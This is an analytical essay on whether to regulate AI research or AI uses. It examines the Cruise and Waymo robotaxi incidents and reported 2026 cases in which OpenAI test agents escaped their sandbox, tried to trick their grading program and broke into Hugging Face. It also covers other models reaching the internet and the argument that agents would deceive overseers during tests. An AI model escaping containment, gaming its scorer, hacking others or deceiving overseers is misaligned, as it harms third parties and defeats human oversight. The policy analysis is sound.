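Etzioni mostly argued from the prediction. In the 2017 op-ed he wrote that it was too late to hold AI back. In 2018 he quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and he warned that the United States would suffer economically and militarily if it fell behind. LeCun and Ng argued more from the judgement. In their 2023 conversation, LeCun called the proposed pause obscurantist and said that regulating research would only reduce the knowledge people could use to make AI safer. He thought it premature to design safety measures for human-level AI before anyone had a blueprint for it, and compared this to designing seat belts before cars existed. Ng pointed out that newer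 models were much less toxic than earlier ones, so developers had made AI safer by continuing to work on it.

LeCun also compared the pause to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press, which he blamed for the empire's intellectual decline. He used the comparison again in November 2026, against Anthropic's chief executive, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic denied that it had ever sought a ban on open-weight models.

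#### Will rivals stop?

A good deal of evidence supports the prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but they see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. Foreign states can match the most advanced models within months, and openly available models are also only months behind. They consider American controls on chip exports far less effective than nuclear controls at keeping dangerous capabilities scarce. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* sets out the political argument that no pause could last because the United States and China each desperately fear falling behind.

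But companies did slow down in 2026, at least briefly. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, after its own security incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower gains in capability, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown. This shows that a competitive developer will sometimes stop when it is frightened enough, though not that a rival country would accept a treaty. Alexander Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the fatalistic view that it is too late to act. He told Farrar (2026), in *Harvard Expert: Regulate AI Like Any Other Technology*, that governments should not passively accept AI as inevitable.

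The prediction also matters less for some rules than for others. If China is a few months behind, a year's ban on training would probably end the United States' lead. A requirement to secure test environments should reduce that lead much less. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release, if developers do it well, could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities.

#### Would stopping be wrong?

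David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that he wanted an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on frontier AI development. Because he asks every country to stop, the objection that China would overtake a country that stopped alone doesn't apply. Critics could object that China will never sign, but that would show only that his plan is impractical. To show that the research is worth its risks, they would need an argument about benefits, such as Ng's claim that AI is like electricity and that its good uses far outstrip the bad ones.

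*AI is not normal technology* supports some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies for different reasons. It argues that they are wrong to infer from AI's gradual impact that it resembles past technologies. It also argues that because AI is abnormal, the United States mustn't slow its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. So a person can accept the fourth premise while expecting far more disruption from AI than LeCun or Ng does.

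Ng has allowed one exception to the rule against restricting research. At the Asilomar conference in California in 1975, biologists agreed to contain experiments with recombinant DNA, and Ng thought they were right because a new disease could escape and infect people. He saw no realistic risk of AI escaping, since a system would have to outwit billions of people who didn't want it to. OpenAI's agents did escape in 2026, though on nothing like that scale. Ng's reason for accepting containment in biology therefore seems to apply to some AI tests, even if he is right that extinction is far-fetched. In September 2026 he still called extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*. He also called cybersecurity a real risk and wanted better testing and safeguards.

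Some rules on AI development would add to safety knowledge. According to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, wants the law to make researchers post information about their training runs in a public database that anyone can monitor in real time. This might help foreign competitors, but it is very unlikely to reduce what outsiders know about AI. Amodei's latest proposal is closer to what LeCun objects to. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei wants a legal "speed limit" on the use of AI to build the next AI. The limit would deliberately slow research, so its supporters need to show that the extra time is worth the delay in benefits.

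### Premise 5: inquiry and computing deserve protection

Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think the belief that AI might catastrophically escape control is one such belief. Nobody can estimate the probability of an escape from similar past events, as car insurers do for accidents, or from a precise model, as poker players do for hands, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Requiring a licence to train a model restricts people based on these guesses, while public spending on defences doesn't restrict them. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the scholars and campaigners who opposed SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority.

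They cite encryption as a precedent. The US government once controlled exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, similarly considers government mandates and restrictions on innovation the most significant threats to AI's expressive power.

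The precedent fits some AI rules much better than others. Controls on encryption could make a lone programmer a criminal for publishing code. SB 53 applies to training runs that very few organisations can afford, and a company that publishes its risk framework can still study whatever it likes. Freedom of inquiry has also never included a right to endanger strangers, which is why hospitals need consent for experiments on patients. The principle about controversial beliefs applies to developers too, since a company whose computers a test agent might attack can reasonably reject the developer's belief that the test is safe.

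Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about what restrictions lead to. As training gets cheaper, a government that wants to keep a capability scarce has to control smaller developers and open weights, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish or which country they may move to. They ask supporters of strong intervention to say where they would stop. That is a fair question for supporters of bills that would ban superintelligence outright. According to Common Dreams, one such bill in the British Parliament defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities". Officials enforcing such a ban would have to judge what an unfinished system might one day be able to do.

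The challenge is weaker against the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties, because Congress would have to vote again to extend them to smaller developers. The bill's emergency powers raise a more serious concern about liberty, though the limit on how long an order can last at least partly addresses it.

### Premise 6: rules on models entrench the largest firms

Ng wrote in 2023 that some companies were exaggerating AI's risks because they didn't want to compete with open-source software, and that this gave legislators an excuse for rules that would hamper it. He suspected similar motives behind the warnings of September 2026. The investor Steve Eisman said more bluntly that AI companies had no moats (lasting advantages over competitors) and were trying to "manufacture a crisis that will create regulation", as Asianet Newsable reports. Even Vice President JD Vance remarked on the companies' eagerness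 for regulation, in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

LeCun accuses Amodei personally of having always played up the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and leave Amodei in control. But LeCun has had interests too. When he praised openness to the Senate, he worked for Meta, which was then publishing its models' weights. Since almost everyone in this debate has a commercial interest, it is more useful to ask whom a given rule would burden than to question motives.

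The thresholds in American laws mostly burden incumbents, because the heaviest duties in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply only to companies with very large revenues. Use-based rules can be harder on small firms. A start-up that sells hiring software in Europe has to meet most of the same high-risk requirements as a large competitor, with fewer lawyers.

However, a threshold doesn't protect the many small companies that build on models a larger developer gives away. A duty to keep control of every copy would force that developer to stop giving them away, and those companies would suffer. Narayanan and Kapoor add a safety argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If thousands of products rely on a few models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Independent researchers would also lose the deep access that some safety work requires.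 These are good reasons to be careful with rules that would end open release, though even LeCun told the Senate that not every model should be open.

Fear of capture can also lead to the opposite conclusion, that the AI companies' self-interest is a reason for binding rules written by somebody else. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that Amodei's proposals for industry standards may be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation, and it objects to any oversight body that the companies run themselves.

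### The objection that rules on uses also come too early

Communications of the ACM printed Etzioni's article in 2018 with an opposing one by Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. They wanted AI policy to follow "permissionless innovation", under which people may build and sell what they like and the law generally intervenes after something goes wrong. They expected courts, consumer-protection law, insurers and industry standards to deal with most problems. They accepted targeted laws for especially hard problems, possibly including killer robots and police profiling software.

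They mainly argued that people notice the victims of a new technology but overlook the victims of delay. By their account, slow approval of the ulcer drug misoprostol in the 1980s caused up to 15,000 deaths. They also cited a Mercatus model in which a 5 per cent regulatory delay to driverless cars leads to 15,500 needless deaths and a 25 per cent delay leads to 112,400. The model's figures depend on driverless cars turning out far safer than human drivers.

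In both examples, the regulator is delaying a finished or nearly finished product. The argument from forgone benefits therefore applies more directly to rules on uses than to rules on research, whose benefits are further off and harder to count. Anyone who uses it to oppose limits on research has to explain why it doesn't also rule out Etzioni's guidelines.

Etzioni has a partial answer, because his rule on responsibility mostly applies existing law and doesn't make anyone wait for permission. He and his opponents are closer here than the debate format suggests, but they disagree about liability. O'Sullivan and Thierer wanted to keep and expand intermediaries' immunity for what third parties do, while Etzioni wanted whoever built, owned or operated an AI system to be held responsible for the harm it causes. His position seems more consistent with a preference for acting after harm occurs,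 since that approach depends on someone having to pay.

Regulation can also speed up a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. They cite small drones, whose use grew rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes, so they are not natural allies of O'Sullivan and Thierer on this point.

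Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes Thierer's approach as existing law combined with industry self-regulation through "soft law". The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his test for going further as whether a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat". A test agent that has already broken into a company seems to meet that standard, at least for a narrow law about such tests.

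### Narrow products and general-purpose agents

For a narrow product, such as software that looks for tumours in X-rays, most of the argument holds. A health regulator can define the product by its job without deciding what counts as AI. The hospital controls the setting, doctors can check the results against later diagnoses, and the regulator can withdraw a bad version. Rules about the underlying model would add little except cost. The remaining objection, from O'Sullivan and Thierer, is that a slow regulator leads to deaths, which is a reason to approve good products faster.

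Premise 2 is weakest for general-purpose agents. The phishing example supports the premise because the plan is in the attacker's code and the model receives only fragments. An agent that carries out the whole attack has to work out the plan itself, so its developer may be able to spot the plan in the agent's records. That would give the developer some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks. Premise 3 is also weaker for these agents, because one agent may move money, write code and send emails, and no agency has expertise in all three. If the agent is still in testing, it may not be clear that any agency is responsible for it.

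The strength of the premises about rivals, freedom and competition depends more on how strict a rule is than on the kind of system it covers. They are strong reasons to oppose a ban on training and fairly strong reasons to oppose licences, but weak reasons to oppose a duty to report test results or to keep test agents off other people's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor already make an exception for transparency, and the events of July 2026 are a good reason to add one for containment.

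## Driverless cars as a test of the proposal

Etzioni used driverless cars as his example of a tangible impact of AI that governments should regulate. The cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities, where the authorities have regulated them with hardly any rules on AI research, so their record is a fair test of the first half of his proposal. Their record is also relevant to the off switch, because regulators and companies have both had to halt cars already in service.

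### How the United States governs driverless cars

Broadly, the federal government oversees the vehicle and the states decide who may drive it. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves driving software in advance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a suspected defect and require a recall, which the company can often carry out by updating the software remotely. NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, with a deadline that depends on the severity of the crash. The report must cover what happened before, during and after the crash.

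In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars without a driver on public roads and another to deploy them. It also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. The city where the cars operate has little say. According to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco had asked the commission to impose safety requirements before letting the fleets grow.

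Liability works much as it does for other products. An injured person can sue the operator for negligence or the manufacturer over a defect, and neither claim requires a legal definition of AI.

These rules don't govern how a company trains its software. But the testing permit applies before release, so even in Etzioni's favourite example the state licenses part of development. Engineers can run simulations or use a private track without the DMV's permission, but they need a permit once a test car could hit a member of the public. This fits fairly well with reading his proposal as regulation of AI's effects, though requiring a permit is stricter than relying on liability alone.

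### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, one of its cars was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

When the light turned green, both cars set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman was crossing against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic forced her to stop in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

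The Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane, about 0.8 seconds before it reached her. It braked too late, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again with her trapped underneath.

The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and started a routine that pulls the car out of traffic. The routine is meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", which the DMV requires driverless cars to be able to reach. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. It stopped early because her body made a wheel slip and the software registered a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

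So the car's stopping routine caused part of the harm. It was meant to bring the car to a safe state, stopped and doing no further harm, but the software did not have the pedestrian's location. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that moved out of the way quickly. A follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), notes that the car would not have dragged her if it had waited for remote confirmation before moving.

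Koopman also complains that Cruise's engineering consultants kept changing the standard by which they judged the car. They sometimes treated it as a robot with superhuman reactions and sometimes excused it because no human could have reacted in time. A court applying Etzioni's rule on responsibility would have to choose one standard, because the rule makes the company responsible for the car but sets no standard for how well a computer should drive.

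### What Cruise told the regulators

An engineer posted news of the dragging on an internal channel at 3:45 a.m. on 3 October. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise briefed NHTSA and the DMV later that morning, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the utilities commission. Nobody from Cruise mentioned it in either briefing. Staff had planned to play a 45-second video and let regulators ask questions, but the internet connection kept failing.

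The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, but that the staff should have explained what happened either way. That afternoon, Cruise showed the same video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials without connection trouble. They saw the car move again and asked about it.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. That conclusion needs some caution because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) adds that the report contains almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with its parent company.

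In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Under a deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and to three years of conditions. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (Chapman, 2024) dates that penalty to 30 September 2024.

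### How California stopped the cars

The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on 24 October 2023, effective immediately. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A companion order (California DMV, 2023) also suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing. The car in the crash had been running under the deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned that Cruise's test cars might respond just as badly.

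This was a shutdown order, a binding instruction from a public authority to halt an AI system, and it worked without any special switch in the software. The DMV withdrew permission, Cruise obeyed, and the police could impound any car that kept operating. Asking for a hearing did not delay the order. The DMV set no end date and required Cruise to show that it had corrected the problems before it could resume. The order was fairly narrow, since Cruise could still test cars in California with a human at the wheel.

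However, Cruise's cars stayed on the road for 22 days after the crash, partly because the DMV did not receive a copy of the full video until 13 October. The suspension also applied only in California. Cruise chose to pause its driverless cars elsewhere, then on 2 November filed a recall covering 950 driving systems. It said its software update would have kept the car still after the collision. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

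Koopman argues that poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, forced Cruise to shut down. If he is right, a company that had explained the dragging on the first morning might have kept its permits while it fixed the fault. That would have been a reasonable outcome, but the example suggests this kind of regulation depends heavily on what the company reveals.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

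Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a different problem two years later. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

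City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One car may have stopped several times, though some reports treat the figure as a count of cars. San Francisco's county transport agency, SFCTA, reports that workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

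The emergency services struggled to reach anyone who could help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. Waymo told a hearing in March that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. California had already passed a law, AB 1777, that gave driverless car companies until July 2026 to start connecting emergency workers to a human within 30 seconds.

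Halting was not a safe state for these cars. Each one stopped as a precaution, and together they obstructed a city in an emergency. Robotaxis were even blocking one another, so some had to move before others could, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also took down mobile networks, and warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could cause trouble in an earthquake or fire. An off switch that made every car stop where it was could cause the same trouble.

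Waymo eventually halted its service deliberately, telling the cars to pull over and park, then bringing them back to depots in waves. It paused rides on Saturday evening and resumed them on Sunday afternoon, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. This was a much better way to stop a fleet, though it relied on cars that could still drive and receive instructions.

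The Cruise car should have stayed where it was and waited for a human, but many of the Waymo cars waited when they should have moved. Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Etzioni had argued that the danger of AI lies in its autonomy, but in this case a little more autonomy probably makes the streets safer.

### The safety record

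The most useful evidence on crashes comes from a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It compared the company's driverless trips up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities, and found that the driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian. By December 2025 Waymo reported a total of more than 100 million driverless miles. It told KQED in March 2026 that its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in San Francisco, but that is a company claim.

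These differences are large, and better data is unlikely to reverse them. But the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, careful person in a new car. The study covers ordinary streets, not motorways. Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion, because there is only a little over one per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads. The figures also don't show that another company's software is as safe as Waymo's.

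The figures somewhat support O'Sullivan and Thierer's warning that delay can cause deaths. However, California let Waymo build this record while removing Cruise from the road, so a permit system can slow down a bad operator without slowing down a good one.

A good average safety record can also hide failures that matter to a regulator. Before October 2023, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, but the DMV was still right to act on a single crash. Crash rates also leave out delays like the ambulance's 40-minute wait. Officials had to gather that information separately, and by January 2026 Waymo had still not disclosed how many of its cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

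### Why use-based rules worked here

California could regulate these cars by their effects because much of the harm was visible. A bystander called the emergency services two minutes after the Cruise crash, and firefighters found the woman under the car. Cruise left the dragging out of its report, but it could not hide the crash, and another government agency told the DMV about the dragging. An AI agent that copies a company's private files may leave nothing for a bystander to see. The victim may not notice the theft, or may not be able to tell whose agent did it.

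The DMV's authority to act was also clear, because the car, the road and the injured woman were all in California. An AI agent, by contrast, can run on a server in one country for a customer in another and damage a computer in a third.

The permits mattered most for the shutdown because Cruise could not lawfully run its service without the DMV's permission, and the DMV only had to withdraw it. By contrast, nobody needs a licence to run a general-purpose agent. A court could order a company to stop using one, but usually only after somebody had brought a case and shown a legal wrong.

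Cruise knew where its cars were and could update all of them. A developer that keeps its model's weights private is in a similar position, because the model runs on computers the developer controls or rents. The comparison fails for open weights, because the developer has no list of the copies.

Lawmakers could fill some of these gaps by licensing companies that run powerful agents and making them report incidents, much as California and NHTSA do with cars. They would find it harder to expose hidden intrusions or trace every copy of a published model. Even a licence for agents would have to cover testing if it followed the example of cars, because California decides whether a driverless car may use the road before the car goes on sale.

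## Harm before release and the argument for rules on development

A frontier model can do damage without leaving its developer's computers, because it may reach other people's systems over the internet. A driverless car, by contrast, can't hit anyone until it is on a road. The model's developer may also use it for months before anyone outside hears of it. Supporters of development rules argue that a law that applies only from release comes too late. If they are right, governments can't do as Etzioni wanted and leave AI research entirely alone.

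### Why release may be too late

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made most of this argument a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It argued that frontier models needed their own rules for three reasons. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, because developers learn what a model can do only by training and testing it. Developers can't reliably prevent people from misusing a model once it is deployed. Capabilities also spread, because anyone who steals the weights has the whole model, and a developer who publishes them can't take them back. The paper called for safety standards, for registration and reporting so that governments know what companies are building, and for some means of enforcement, possibly including licences.

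Its 24 authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so Ng's suspicions about self-interest apply to it, but those suspicions don't reduce the risk that a model's weights will be stolen.

Each problem calls for a different rule. A government can deal with some misuse by checking a model just before release. Theft becomes possible as soon as training produces something worth stealing, so security rules have to start earlier. Unexpected capabilities are a reason to test a model throughout its training, but they also make it hard to judge a model before training begins.

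Testing may not be enough either. In a 2024 article in Science, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued that AI agents able to plan over long periods much better than people would have an incentive to deceive their overseers, and that tests would probably not reveal this. An agent that can recognise a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over, while a test realistic enough to fool it may give it a real chance to do harm. They concluded that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should control the resources needed to build them. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in a test and left researchers plenty to study, so the agents of 2026 probably don't plan that well.

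Developers also use their models internally before they sell them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that outside researchers understand these internally used models least. It warns that internal use may fall outside laws meant to prevent large-scale harm, although regulators could in theory interpret some of those laws broadly enough to cover it.

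*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains how internal use differs from a product launch. Inside the company, a model may run in a different configuration, with privileged access to the company's systems, on work where mistakes can have serious consequences. When a released product goes wrong, the public notices and the company often fixes it, but outsiders can't complain about an internal system they don't know exists. California's reports on internal use help a little, but they don't place outside observers inside the company.

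### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the attack that followed to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Customers were already using GPT-5.6 models, but OpenAI ran the test version with fewer safeguards.

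The company had several warnings before the attack and learned of its own part in it a week after it ended.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and finds cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a hacking evaluation; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
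| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
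| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to connect the two cases; they tell Hugging Face and stop the evaluation |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work in isolation. About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

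Many of the agents on the board had tasks that nobody could complete, because the test's designers had accidentally included software flaws that an attacker can't exploit. These agents looked for a way to trick the program that scored them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, and less to steal answers. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined in anyway. LeCun's remark that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked is therefore hard to accept, though he was right about the leaky sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

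The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read a limited amount of internal data. They also used a customer's account at a second company, which OpenAI does not name, and broke into an application that another customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. The agents also harmed OpenAI's own research systems, but the company found no effect on its customers' data.

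OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. On 20 July it blocked the evaluation from running anywhere, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and cut its research workloads off from outside networks. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights. Six days later it shut down another version it had since found.

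A law that applied only from release would never have covered the research model. OpenAI also reports that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, so in this respect the public was better protected from the models on sale than from those in the laboratory. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time but didn't know that it needed to. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so it was not trying to protect Hugging Face.

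Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Staff had evidence in May that agents were getting onto the internet, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't understand how much the agents were communicating. This somewhat weakens the claim that dangerous capabilities arrive without warning.

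METR's investigation had limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the period it covered. That period excluded the earlier training incidents and the company's own response. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the agent transcripts they evaluated contained passages that the agents had faked, all on a small scale. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from free computing credits, but it admits that it made some of its editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its findings, but a regulator with a legal right to the records would not need companies to invite it.

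### The other incidents of 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments run by third parties and had broken into three organisations' systems. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes these break-ins and a separate case at Meta, where a misconfigured test gave a model internet access and the model then hacked another company.

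OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run evaded a network restriction and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This incident seems much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but it happened during training, as did the first warning signs in May. Rules that covered only the testing of finished models would have missed both this incident and those warning signs.

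So the problem extends beyond one careless company. The incidents don't show how often tests go wrong, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tests they run.

### Whether existing law already covers these attacks

Etzioni's supporters can reasonably reply that the attack affected Hugging Face, an outside company. If "tangible impact" includes any effect outside the laboratory, his proposal covered the attack from the moment it began. Hacking is already a crime, a company that carelessly injures another can already be sued, and Etzioni's rule on responsibility would stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. On this view, governments need to enforce existing laws rather than supervise research.

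Criminal law fits the case badly, though. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended to break into Hugging Face. Victims can also sue under the statute, but they have to show that somebody violated it, which raises the same question of intent. Etzioni's rule would close this gap. That may be fair when a court is awarding damages, but it is harder to justify imprisoning an engineer for something nobody at the company intended.

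A negligence claim looks more promising. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and OpenAI's own report contains evidence that would help, including the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue. A company that runs a similar test now will find it even harder to argue that it didn't foresee the harm. But American courts often limit damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, and a company whose private code has leaked may struggle to put a price on the damage.

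The victim also has to find out who did it. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and found an OpenAI address when it investigated, so it might eventually have traced the agents without help. A smaller company might not have noticed the attack. To its credit, OpenAI investigated thoroughly and published 37 pages about its own mistakes, but a system of liability shouldn't depend on the defendant's willingness to do that.

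The disagreement is mostly about how much harm an escape could cause. If the worst realistic case is a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, a developer can pay for the damage, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful. Liability and insurance might then provide most of the regulation needed. But if an escaped agent could help to start an epidemic or disable a power grid, no developer could compensate everyone, and a court judgment would come too late for those who died. Nothing that happened in 2026 came close to that. Still, about 700 agents attacked a company whose only connection to their developer's test was that it hosted data they were seeking, and it seems unwise to assume that more capable agents would do no worse.

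The reply therefore supports Etzioni's claim that a developer should answer for the harm its systems cause, but it doesn't show that liability makes precautions in the laboratory unnecessary. The law already combines liability with required precautions in other areas. For example, a factory that poisons a river has to pay for the damage, but it also has to follow rules about storing chemicals.

### Containment rules

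The mildest development rules would govern how researchers run dangerous experiments but leave them free to choose the subject. A well-known model is biology, where laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is enough for harmless strains of *E. coli* and requires little more than good laboratory habits. Scientists may study viruses such as Ebola, but only at level 4, where staff work in sealed suits or sealed cabinets and filters clean the air before it leaves the building.

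Anthropic borrowed this idea in 2023 for its AI Safety Levels, which are voluntary. A binding version might let developers test ordinary chatbots anywhere, but require them to test an agent with strong hacking skills and disabled safeguards on machines with no connection to the internet or the rest of the company's network. Ng has already accepted the principle for biology.

The comparison with biosafety levels is weaker in two respects. A biologist usually knows which microbe is in the dish and can look up the right level, but a developer often tests a model to find out what it can do, so it would have to start at a strict level and relax the precautions later. A model may also look for gaps in the laboratory's defences, which a microbe doesn't do. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may find unknown weaknesses and attack the systems that are supposed to control them,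 and recommends several independent safeguards so that an agent has to defeat all of them.

The events of July suggest which containment rules would have helped. A duty to stop a test at the first sign of escape would have ended the evaluation on 27 June. But OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and made repairs, and agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed. A rule requiring developers only to stop and fix the fault would probably have delayed the attack without preventing it. To prevent it, inspectors would have had to ask why the test machines had any route to the outside.

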